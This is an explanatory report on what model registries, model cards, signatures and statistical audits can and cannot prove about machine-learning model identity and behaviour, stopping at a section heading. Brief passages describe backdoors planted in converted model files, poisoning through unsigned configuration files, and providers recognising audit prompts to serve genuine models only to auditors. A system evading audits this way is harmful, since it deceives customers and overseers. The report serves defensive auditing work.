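# Limits of model registries and documentation as controls on machine-learning model behaviour

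## What are model registries, model cards and governance metadata, and what would it mean to certify behaviour?

A model registry is a record of machine-learning models and their versions, owners and status. Companies keep registries of the models they build or buy, public websites list models for anyone to download, and some governments keep registries of the systems they regulate. A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, giving its intended use, test results and known limits. Engineers, buyers and regulators consult these records when deciding whether to deploy a model, hoping to learn how it will behave in use.

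A machine-learning model is a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which can run to billions in large models. The program takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and uses the weights to perform a series of arithmetic operations on it. It then outputs a label, a score or, if it is a language model, text generated one fragment at a time. Programmers write the operations, but a training procedure sets the weights. The procedure typically starts from random numbers, compares the model's outputs with examples, and repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, who specialize in AI documentation, describe machine-learning models as designed to identify patterns and make predictions from a statistical analysis of data.

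Developers can train a language model to refuse to recommend a drug dose by showing it examples of refusals or rewarding refusals during training, and then observing what it does. No line of the model's code states this rule, whereas a payroll program has code that sets overtime pay at time and a half, which the writer of its manual can copy. People who document the model's behaviour are therefore reporting observations and intentions.

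### Three kinds of registry

A company's internal registry is mainly a record-keeping tool. The one in MLflow, an open-source toolkit for managing models, gives each registered model a unique name, numbers its versions, and links each version to the training run that produced it. Staff can add tags, short labels such as "validation_status:approved". They can also give one version an alias, such as "champion", and send live traffic to whichever version has it. Moving the alias to another version changes the model that customers reach without changing the name that other software calls.

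A public hub is a website where outsiders publish and download models. The largest in common use is Hugging Face. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public model records there, of which 97,940 had more than 100 downloads. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes the card as a text file in the model's folder, with metadata at the top for the licence, training datasets, base model and test results. Uploaders or their software fill in these fields, but uploaders can also leave them blank, because Hugging Face does not require a card for publishing (*Building a model card*). Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, keeps a sparser record of each model, with its name, size, date of last change and digest (a short fingerprint computed from the model's contents).

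Government registers vary more. The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database where companies register their high-risk systems, and scholars have proposed national registries for the largest models. An entry in such a register identifies a company, a product and a purpose, and the officials who maintain the register do not need to handle the model's weights.

An entry in a company's registry might look like the following, for an invented customer-service model called Larch.

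| Field | Specimen value | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | larch-support | The team that registers the model |
| Version | 7 | The registry software, which adds one each time |
| Digest | sha256: 9f2c…e41b | Software, from the model file |
| Owner | Customer Service Engineering | A member of staff |
| Approval stage | Approved | A reviewer, or a script that reads a test score |
| Linked card | Larch-support version 7, model card | The developers |

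Anyone who has the file can recompute the digest and compare it with the one in the table, but readers have to trust the person or process that supplied every other value.

### The model card as its inventors proposed it

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the model card in response to a series of failures discovered only after companies had deployed their models. Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators went on to show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that developers supplied at the time gave users little warning of this. The card was meant to be a one- or two-page record that would clarify a model's intended uses and discourage unsuitable ones.

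The proposed card has nine sections. *Model Details* names the developer, date, version, type and licence. *Intended Use* lists the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. *Factors* covers the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary. The writer lists both the factors that probably matter and those that were tested, and explains any difference. *Metrics* gives the measures of error and the reasons for choosing them. *Evaluation Data* and *Training Data* describe the datasets, though Mitchell and colleagues accepted that training data may be proprietary and that the card may then give only a few basic facts about it. *Quantitative Analyses* gives the results for each factor and for combinations of factors, such as age and gender together. The last two sections are *Ethical Considerations* and *Caveats and Recommendations*.

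Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards. The first was for a model that detects smiles in photographs. They thought that skin type, lighting and camera might all affect the results, but the public dataset had labels only for age and gender, so they tested those two and recorded in the card that the other labels were missing. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The second card was for a classifier of "toxic" comments from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Version 1 had performed badly on comments that contained words such as "gay" or "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, which is a good argument for writing a new card with every release. They also warned in the card that the synthetic test comments covered only a small and very specific set.

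Both of these models are narrow. A smile detector has two possible answers, so every error it makes is either a false positive or a false negative, even if the test photographs do not cover every face. A language model may produce any text in reply to any text, so nobody can list all the ways it can be wrong. Developers of language models have kept the card's headings, but the results under them cover only a selection of the unlimited number of possible tests.

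### System cards, bills of materials and governance metadata

Developers of the most capable language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also publish system cards. A system card is a longer report on a deployed model, sometimes more than a hundred pages, that describes the developer's safety tests and the safeguards around the model, such as input and output filters.

An AI bill of materials is closer to an ingredients list. Erfan and colleagues say that a model card mainly documents behaviour and intended use, while a bill of materials sets out facts about the supply chain (base models, datasets, licences, links to sources) in a form that software can read. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a voluntary list of minimum elements for these documents. Its seven groups cover the document itself, the system,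 and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The agencies ask for a digest of the model file, or the word "unknown" if the writer has no access to the file. They considered but rejected a separate entry for how much autonomy a system has, partly because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy through other rules. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI, but according to *AIBoMGen* (2026) few organisations have adopted them.

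Governance metadata are machine-readable statements that an operator attaches to a deployed model or agent to record details such as its version, permitted uses, permissions and approval status. The approval tag in MLflow is a simple example. Policy Cards, a proposed format for stating what an agent may and may not do, are more elaborate.

### Records and controls

A record informs people and has an effect only if someone reads it and acts on it, whereas a control prevents something or makes it harder even if nobody reads anything. A registry can contain both, and a single field can change from one to the other. In SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for building models, a new version can wait in the registry with the status "pending", and this status field becomes a control if the company uses Amazon's project templates. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that, with these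 templates, changing the status to "approved" starts the deployment of that version, and changing it from "approved" to "rejected" starts the deployment of the latest version that is still approved.

The approval gate controls which version reaches customers through that route, but not what the version outputs afterwards. The company sets the standard for passing. Amazon advises approving a version if it meets the company's own requirements, and AWS's *ModelPackageModelCard* adds that organisations may review cards by different criteria. A company can also write code that sets the status from a test result, and an approval then carries the same information as that result.

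Some mixtures are weaker. For example, an uploader on Hugging Face can tag a model as unsuitable for some audiences, and its page then displays a warning that visitors can click past.

Few designers of these tools claimed that they could guarantee behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the accuracy of a card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and wanted outside audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) as well. Chmielinski and colleagues want documentation to be mandatory because it supports responsible use, makes developers reflect on their choices and gives auditors something to work from, but they call it "necessary but not sufficient for accountability". The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group likewise warns that a bill of materials does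 not improve security unless it is used with other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. Vendors sometimes promise more. Domino Data Lab's *Register and govern models* offers a registry and a review process "to ensure that models meet organizational policies and regulations". That promise covers a model's behaviour only as far as those policies and regulations do.

### Four claims in one sentence

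People use registry entries and cards to make four different claims:

- **Identity:** this file is that file.
- **Provenance:** the developer made the model in this way, from this base model and this data.
- **Measured performance:** the model scored *s* on test *T* in configuration *C*. The configuration is everything besides the weights that can change the output, such as the developer's standing instructions, the tools the model can call, the filters and the numerical precision.
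- **Future behaviour:** in use, the model will do *Y*, or will never do *Y*.

All four fit easily into one sentence. Suppose that the card for the invented model reads: "Larch-support version 7, fine-tuned from Larch-base on 40,000 reviewed customer conversations, refused 98% of the 500 requests in our medical-advice test and will not give dosing advice." (To fine-tune a model is to train it further on a smaller set of examples.)

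| Words on the card | Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Larch-support version 7" | Identity | A digest from a trusted source that matches the file, and some proof that the running service uses this file |
| "fine-tuned from Larch-base on 40,000 reviewed customer conversations" | Provenance | Training records that the developer could not have altered afterwards, or a repeat of the training |
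| "refused 98% of the 500 requests" | Measured performance | The test requests, the configuration and the scoring rule, and a second run by someone else |
| "will not give dosing advice" | Future behaviour | A reason to expect refusals on requests that nobody has tried, or a separate control that blocks such advice |

Evidence for one of these claims does not by itself establish the others. A buyer may have the right file but a false account of its training data, and even an honest account of the training does not establish the test score. The step from performance to future behaviour is the easiest to miss, because "refused" and "will not give" look so similar. The score covers 500 requests that someone has already sent, while the promise covers every request that any customer will send, including wordings that no one has thought of yet. The promise may already be false, since the model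 did not refuse ten of the 500 requests, and some of those ten may have been about doses.

### What it means to certify

"Certification" has a settled meaning in product testing and inspection. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines it as a statement by a third party that an object has fulfilled specified requirements. When the supplier makes the statement, the term is "declaration", and checks by an outside consultant whom the supplier controls still count as the supplier's own. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, rejects "self-certification" to avoid this confusion. By these definitions, a developer's model card is at most a declaration, and so is an approval that a company enters in its own registry.

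For models, a slightly wider sense of "certify" is more useful, because some evidence needs no third party. To certify a claim is to give evidence for it, under stated conditions, that does not rest on the claimant's word alone. A buyer who recomputes a digest has such evidence. The claim must also be definite. ISO/IEC define a requirement as a stated need or expectation, and the word "safe" alone on a model card gives an assessor nothing to check.

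The same vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. This distinction almost exactly matches the one between measured performance and future behaviour. An assessor could verify that Larch refused 490 requests out of 500, but could at best validate the promise about dosing advice, and only for a specified use.

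A certificate that shows only that future performance is plausible can still be valuable. People rely on such certificates when they ride in lifts, because well-understood physics connects the load in the test to the loads in use, and because inspectors come back. The ISO/IEC terms accordingly include surveillance, the repeated checks that keep a statement valid, and withdrawal, for when the object no longer meets the requirements. A certificate of a model's behaviour would need a reason, as physics provides for lifts, to expect that behaviour on tested inputs carries over to untested ones. It would also need a way to establish that the model in service is still the one the assessor tested.

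## What does a registry entry prove about a model file?

The digest is the only value in the Larch entry that a buyer can check independently. Registries that support signing use digests in four steps to tie a name to a set of files.

1. The publisher's software runs each file through a hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest.
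2. The software lists the file names and digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should hold.
3. The registry stores the files, the manifest and the signature under the model's name and version.
4. The downloader's software recomputes every digest, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. This key is enough to check signatures but not to make them.

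The signature matters because an attacker who can replace a file in the registry can often also replace the digest stored next to it. The attacker would need the private key to forge the signature.

### The state of model signing

Engineers at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA have turned this procedure into a common format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers the whole manifest. A publisher can therefore sign the weights together with the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments for the model.

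Publishers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, a public signing service. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service issues a short-lived certificate that links the signature to a named developer or training job. It also records the signature in a public log, so a company can watch for models an insider has signed in its name without permission.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Google's Kaggle, a public hub, has tried a system that automatically signs each model with the uploader's identity, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Fewer operators check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking remains a manual step when a server downloads a model,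 although Red Hat ships a tool that can run the check before a model server starts. Using such a tool makes the signature a control, because a file that fails the check never runs.

A successful signature check proves that the downloader has the same bytes that someone signed with a particular key. It cannot detect problems that arose before signing, such as poisoned training data, or whether the signer stole the key. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that Sigstore covers neither the provenance of the training data nor the model's outputs. An NVIDIA illustration shows the company's catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Downloaders check signatures in this catalogue against NVIDIA's certificate, so a match shows that the copy was signed with NVIDIA's key, but not how Meta trained the model.

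The signature also covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which people often edit after release. The paper's attack works through those unsigned files, so signing and checking the complete release would prevent it.

### From the signed weights to the file that people run

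People who run language models on their own computers often download a converted copy instead of the developer's original. The converter quantizes the weights, storing them with fewer bits so that the model fits into less memory. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, while the copies use two to eight.

In GGUF, the file format that Ollama and similar tools use, the converter divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a scale and often an offset for each block, and a small whole number for each weight. The program that runs the model multiplies this number by the scale and adds any offset to recover an approximate weight. Two bits can represent only four whole numbers, so the weights in a block can take only four values. If these are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, a weight of 0.08 becomes 0.05.

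The converter searches for the scale that keeps the total rounding error in the block small. Calibration can improve this search. The converter runs the original model on sample text and records in an importance matrix how much each weight matters to the computation. The search then allows larger errors in unimportant weights to reduce the errors in important ones.

The person who converts a model is often a volunteer with no connection to its developer, and the developer's signature does not cover the converted copy. The volunteer could sign the copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who had planted a backdoor in it could sign it just as validly. A third party can check whether the copy is a faithful conversion by repeating the conversion and comparing digests.

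Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to reproduce the conversion. The original weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a full record of the software build that did the conversion. The GGUF format has no field for it.

These files can sometimes be reproduced. Liu and Tsai took eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation and could rebuild only one from its model card. After they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each group of weights, they rebuilt seven of the eight exactly. With a little more disclosure, a registry could let outsiders check this part of a model's provenance.

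### The Ollama audit

A file can pass even this check and still be useless. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested the official library of Ollama, which calls each downloadable version of a model a tag. The audit covered all 305 tags that could write code, followed instructions, stated their quantization level and were no larger than 8 GB. They came from 15 model lines.

Patodiya first tested each tag on 15 short Python problems, chosen because every working version of one model family could solve all of them. If a tag solved no more than two while high-precision versions of the same model did much better, Patodiya tested it on the full benchmark of 164 problems. Seven tags (2.3%) were non-functional, solving at most six of the 164. Four were versions of Alibaba's small programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and one was a version of Microsoft's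 Phi-3.5-mini.

Some of the failures were obvious. When asked for a function that returns the length of a string, one Qwen version produced unrelated words until it reached the output limit. Another wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of its purpose, then stopped without writing the function's body.

The five files in Ollama's library were exact conversions of the developers' weights, so corruption does not explain why they solved none of the 164 problems. Patodiya checked this by converting the original Qwen and Phi weights again, without calibration. All 434 tensors (the arrays that store a model's weights) in each of the four Qwen files matched the rebuilt ones exactly. So did all 197 in the Phi file, once Patodiya had set 32 of them to the lower precision used in the library's version. The rebuilt files also solved none of the problems.

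With the same weights and software, calibration using an importance matrix raised the number of problems the 2-bit Qwen version solved from zero to between 106 and 113, depending on the sample text. Two of the 3-bit versions went from zero to 76–89 and 80–86. The remaining 3-bit version solved at most 30, and the Phi model improved only from 21 to 37 in the like-for-like comparison. Ollama's 4-bit version of the Qwen model, which takes up more space, solved 132.

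Even if the registry had recorded the full conversion procedure, including whether it used calibration, a buyer would still have had to run the file to find out whether it worked. The same uncalibrated procedure produced working files for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is half the size of the one that failed. Running the file is quick, since the 15-problem screen took about 30 seconds per tag on a consumer graphics card.

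The audit has several limits. All seven failures were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of small models, the tests covered only Python, and most of the calibration evidence comes from one Qwen model. Patodiya did not rebuild the two Llama files, so the cause of their failure is unknown. The audit is also a preprint by a single author, who used an AI system to write the scripts and run the experiments.

Patodiya's first diagnosis was also wrong. The original version of the preprint called the Qwen and Phi files defective because another distributor's conversions worked, but that distributor had used calibration. A GitHub user suggested that calibration explained the difference, and the rebuilds then disproved the first diagnosis. The later result is easier to trust because it rests on an exact comparison of the weights that others can repeat with the published scripts.

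### The same digest with different behaviour

The Ollama failures were at least properties of the files. The configuration is usually outside the weights file, and an operator can change it without changing the file's digest:

- the **system prompt**, the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message;
- the **chat template**, the pattern of markers that separates instructions, questions and replies;
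- the **sampling settings**, which control how the software picks each fragment of text from the probabilities that the model computes;
- the **tools** that the model can call, such as a search engine or a customer database;
- the **retrieved documents** that the operator's software looks up and adds to the question;
- the **inference software**, which carries out the arithmetic on a particular kind of chip.

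If Larch answers refund questions from a retrieved policy document, replacing that document changes its answers at once, but the registry entry still correctly reads version 7.

The chat template alone can determine whether a model works. Patodiya tested two community conversions of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B that came without a template, so Ollama used a generic one. The model kept generating extra conversation turns and solved only 16 of 164 problems in one version and 18 in the other. With the template documented by the model's developer, the same two files solved 98 and 101. Patodiya first attributed the failures to the graphics hardware, which suggests how hard such causes are to find from the outside. Some GGUF files do include a template, which the digest then covers, but the software can still apply a different one.

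In April 2026, Anthropic changed the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A new instruction limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

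Two other changes had added to the complaints. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug was deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The model weights stayed the same throughout, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a separate series of faults that inference software caused in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A wrong setting on another group of servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A compiler bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable next fragment of text, and the same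 prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Checking the weights file would have caught none of these faults. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says more generally that current methods verify the model file but not the complete environment in which it runs. An operator could also compute digests of the system prompt, templates and software, and would then at least know when one of them had changed. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the customer also has to establish that the provider is running the registered file.

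### A different digest with the same behaviour

Model files with different digests can also give the same answers. Patodiya's rebuilt Qwen files had the same weights as Ollama's but different metadata, including the name, the licence and the default sampling settings. Any such difference changes a digest of the whole file, but the two sets of files gave byte-for-byte identical answers on all 15 screening problems.

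Even a difference in the stored weights may have no measurable effect. Liu and Tsai converted one model twice, changing only the compiler setting that controls how certain calculations are rounded. The weights differed, but the two versions had perplexities (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 10.750 and 10.744, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one model at one quantization level, and versions with similar perplexity may still answer some prompts differently.

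A mismatched digest shows that a file has changed but not how much the change matters, because correcting a licence field alters the digest as completely as replacing the model does. Computing a separate digest for each tensor, as Liu and Tsai did, helps to identify harmless changes by showing whether the weights have changed. If they have, somebody needs to test the model again.

### What an internal registry is good for

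Registries are most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose Larch version 7 starts giving customers advice about drug doses. If the company's registry links each version to the services that use it, staff can find every service that runs version 7, including those another department set up. Without those links, they would have to ask around and would probably miss some.

Digests help with this search because people rename files. Patodiya found that the faulty Phi file in Ollama's library was byte-identical to two files on Hugging Face with unrelated names, so a search by digest would find both. A third upload had the same weights but a different digest, and only a comparison of the tensors revealed it.

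Staff can then restore a version that worked, which in MLflow means moving the "champion" alias back to version 6. Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults shows why the record needs to cover software as well as weights. The company traced a fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 to a change in its sampling code and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, when users' reports seemed to fit the same bug, and later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. Finding the causes had taken weeks, partly because Anthropic had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes. A dated record of every change to a model's configuration would have given the engineers a short list to test, though it would not have identified the faulty change by itself.

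If a registry entry names a model's owner, anyone who finds a fault knows whom to tell, and a particular person or team is responsible for deciding whether to withdraw the model. That owner may still leave a faulty model in place. Patodiya reported the faulty Qwen files on Ollama's public issue tracker, but in October 2026 the library was still serving them unchanged, with no warning on their pages.

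## How can an outsider tell which model is answering, and tie test results to it?

A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the model file, so they cannot compute its digest. Their software sends a model name and a prompt to an endpoint, the web address where a provider serves a particular model, and gets text back. The provider may publish the digest of the file it claims to run, but the customer cannot link that digest to the machine that produced the answer.

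Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the advertised name, and providers can have several reasons for it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give cost as the first. A provider that sells access to the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 could answer with the 70-billion version, or with a quantized copy, and keep the difference. It might also send requests to a less busy variant at peak times, which may be well meant but still gives customers a model they did not choose. Some providers change a model without telling anyone, by fine-tuning it or updating the software that runs it. Many customers also buy through resellers, who may not know what the upstream company is running.

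### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

The tested model can also differ from the public one when nobody is trying to save money. On the website LMArena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's rating. In a statement published on 8 April 2025 and preserved on the blog of the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena said that its leaderboard entry for Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta "should have made it clearer". In its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, Meta had praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and then attributed a rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". That rating was above GPT-4o's and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

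LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the version Meta had put on Hugging Face. A user's post in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* ranks that version 32nd. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

The rating was real, and Meta had disclosed the variant, though not prominently. Someone who downloaded Maverick from Hugging Face and checked its digest would have had the right file, but the score was for another model. Researchers later reported that LMArena had privately tested as many as 27 Meta models in one month before the launch, and that nothing guaranteed that the ranked version matched the public one. According to a press article on a mailing list run by Nexa, LMArena called their account misleading and said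 it publishes a score only for the model a company releases.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An outsider cannot identify a model by comparing its reply to one prompt with a trusted copy's reply, because a language model normally picks each fragment of text partly at random. The replies can differ even with the randomness switched off. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services that offered Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with each model set to always choose the most probable fragment. The replies never exactly matched those from the team's own copies, probably because different chips and serving software do the arithmetic slightly differently.

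Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers statistically. Their test works as follows.

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 short passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the service, and as many from a reference copy with the same sampling settings.
3. A program measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
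4. The program shuffles the two sets together many times and repeats the measurement. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

The measure in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In words, it is the average similarity of two answers from the reference, plus the average similarity of two answers from the service, minus twice the average similarity of one answer from each. In symbols,

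MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from the reference distribution P, y and y′ are answers from the service's distribution Q, E is an average, and k is a similarity score. Gao and colleagues mostly use a simple score that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same fragment or character.

Suppose the only prompt asks for a colour, and k is 1 for two identical answers and 0 otherwise. The reference model returns "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the service returns each half the time. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The squared distance is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the service had the same distribution as the reference model.

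In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical quantized or watermarked model 77.4% of the time. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text to recognise it later.) The test nearly always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but detected a swap between Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published weights. An endpoint passed if it matched the weights at either full or 16-bit precision, so serving a model at 16-bit precision did not by itself make an endpoint fail. The answers from one provider's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Auditing an endpoint with one set of prompts cost at most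 a dollar.

The eleven failures are evidence of a difference, and the cause could be quantization, a watermark, a wrong sampling setting or another model. The distance is only a rough guide to quality. On a programming test, it explained about 39% of the variation in how far the endpoints' scores differed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, an audited company whose endpoints all passed.

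The method needs a reference to compare against. For an open model, anyone with enough hardware can run the published weights. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5, outsiders have only the developer's own service. They can compare a reseller's output with it, or compare its current output with samples they saved earlier, but they cannot check that the developer's service runs the model it names.

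### What happens when the provider substitutes only sometimes

A provider can weaken the test by sending only a fraction p of the queries to a substitute. If the substitute's distribution is Q, customers see the mixture (1 − p)P + pQ, which differs from P by p(Q − P). Since MMD² is a squared distance, it shrinks by the square of p:

MMD²(P, (1 − p)P + pQ) = p² × MMD²(P, Q).

In the colour example, a service that uses the substitute for one query in ten answers "blue" 77% of the time instead of 80%, and the squared distance falls from 0.18 to 0.0018. The random error in the estimated squared distance shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers sampled, so the auditor needs about 100 times as many to see the difference as clearly, for example 25,000 instead of 250.

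In Cai and colleagues' experiments on Llama models with 70 billion weights, the test flagged a service only about 5% of the time when an 8-bit copy gave a fifth of the answers, which is how often it would flag an honest service. On smaller models, it detected the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time even when that copy gave every answer.

A hundredfold increase in samples would raise the cost of the most expensive Wikipedia audit that Gao and colleagues ran from 14 cents to only 14 dollars. The provider saves money only on the tenth of its traffic that it sends to the substitute. However, an auditor who sends 25 prompts a thousand times each is easy to notice. A provider that recognises the prompts can answer them with the genuine model and serve everyone else the substitute, and extra samples will not then expose it. The auditor therefore needs prompts that look like ordinary customers'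 questions, and has to keep changing them.

Cai and colleagues tried several other checks, mainly on quantized copies, and most did worse than the equality test.

| Check | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | About 50% accuracy between original and quantized copies, the same as guessing | Works between unrelated models, not between copies at different precision |
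| Ask the model what it is | Usually gives the family or developer; correct on size or precision less than 5% of the time | A system prompt can supply a false name |
| Run a benchmark | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its 8-bit copy 77.8% | Providers can recognise published questions |
| Look for identical replies | No exact matches in 100 prompts | Honest services fail too |
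| Compare log probabilities | Sensitive even to quantization | Many providers withhold them, and the auditor needs the weights |

Log probabilities record the probability the model assigned to each fragment of its output. They carry much more information than the text alone, and Cai and colleagues rate them the strongest software-only check. But the values shifted slightly when the team ran the same model on another chip or with other software. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service did not supply log probabilities.

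### Fingerprints and the audit of resellers

An equality test can show that a service differs from the reference model, but not which model it is running instead. Fingerprinting methods are meant to identify that model. The auditor asks many known models a fixed set of questions and records the pattern of each model's answers, then asks the service the same questions and looks for the closest pattern.

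Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used a fingerprinting tool named LLMmap to audit "shadow APIs". These resellers offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries the developers do not serve, without documenting where they send the requests. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and audited eight models at each of three popular resellers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one but at an unusually large distance.

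The 45.83% failure rate comes from three unofficial resellers, and Zhang and colleagues decline to extend it even to the other 14, though people have quoted it as if it described the whole market. In four of the 11 failures, the nearest match was another company's model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5, for example, looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Most of the others matched a relative of the advertised model, and one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the more expensive GPT-5, which is hard to explain as a way of saving money.

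To estimate LLMmap's error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six test endpoints, three that served the model they claimed to serve and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. The equality test had a false alarm rate of 4.67% and missed 18.67% of the substitutions. If those rates hold for real services, false alarms would account for at most about one of the 11 failures. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of a model's identity but not proof, because LLMmap can only choose among the models in its collection.

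Their results also show that identity and performance are only loosely connected. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical licensing questions was about 37% there, against 83.82% through Google's own service. A changed configuration might explain the gap, though Zhang and colleagues did not establish the cause. Another endpoint was sold as GPT-4o-mini but appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B. When they ran Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 42.93% on graduate-level science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, so a customer who checked only that score would have accepted the substitute. Qwen2.5-7B fell clearly behind only on competition mathematics, where it scored 3.33% against 14.44%.

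Auditing can be very cheap. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses trivial requests with one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Language models are bad at producing random answers, and each has its own biases. Bruckner put ten such requests to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times each, and compared the frequencies of the answers. This cost $34.44, or 21 cents per model. Because the requests are ordinary and easy to reword, a provider would struggle to distinguish them from normal traffic.

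The method can be set to reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept 7.3% of impostors, which is its equal error rate. With about 120 one-word queries per audit, the rate rises to 10.6%. In a marketplace with 1,000 endpoints, 100 of them dishonest, an error rate of 7.3% would mean catching about 93 of the dishonest endpoints and accusing about 66 honest ones, so roughly two in five accusations would be wrong. The test is good for choosing which endpoints to examine more closely. It does not work on models that always reason before they answer, because the habit it measures shows only in a direct reply.

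That calculation used other models as impostors, and these are easier to detect than a quantized copy of the same model. The genuine trials were also easy, since each compared two halves of a single model's answers. When Bruckner compared different providers of supposedly the same model, 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than the range he had found for different models. Some of those providers may have been cheating, and others may have used different settings.

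### Honest changes that look like substitution

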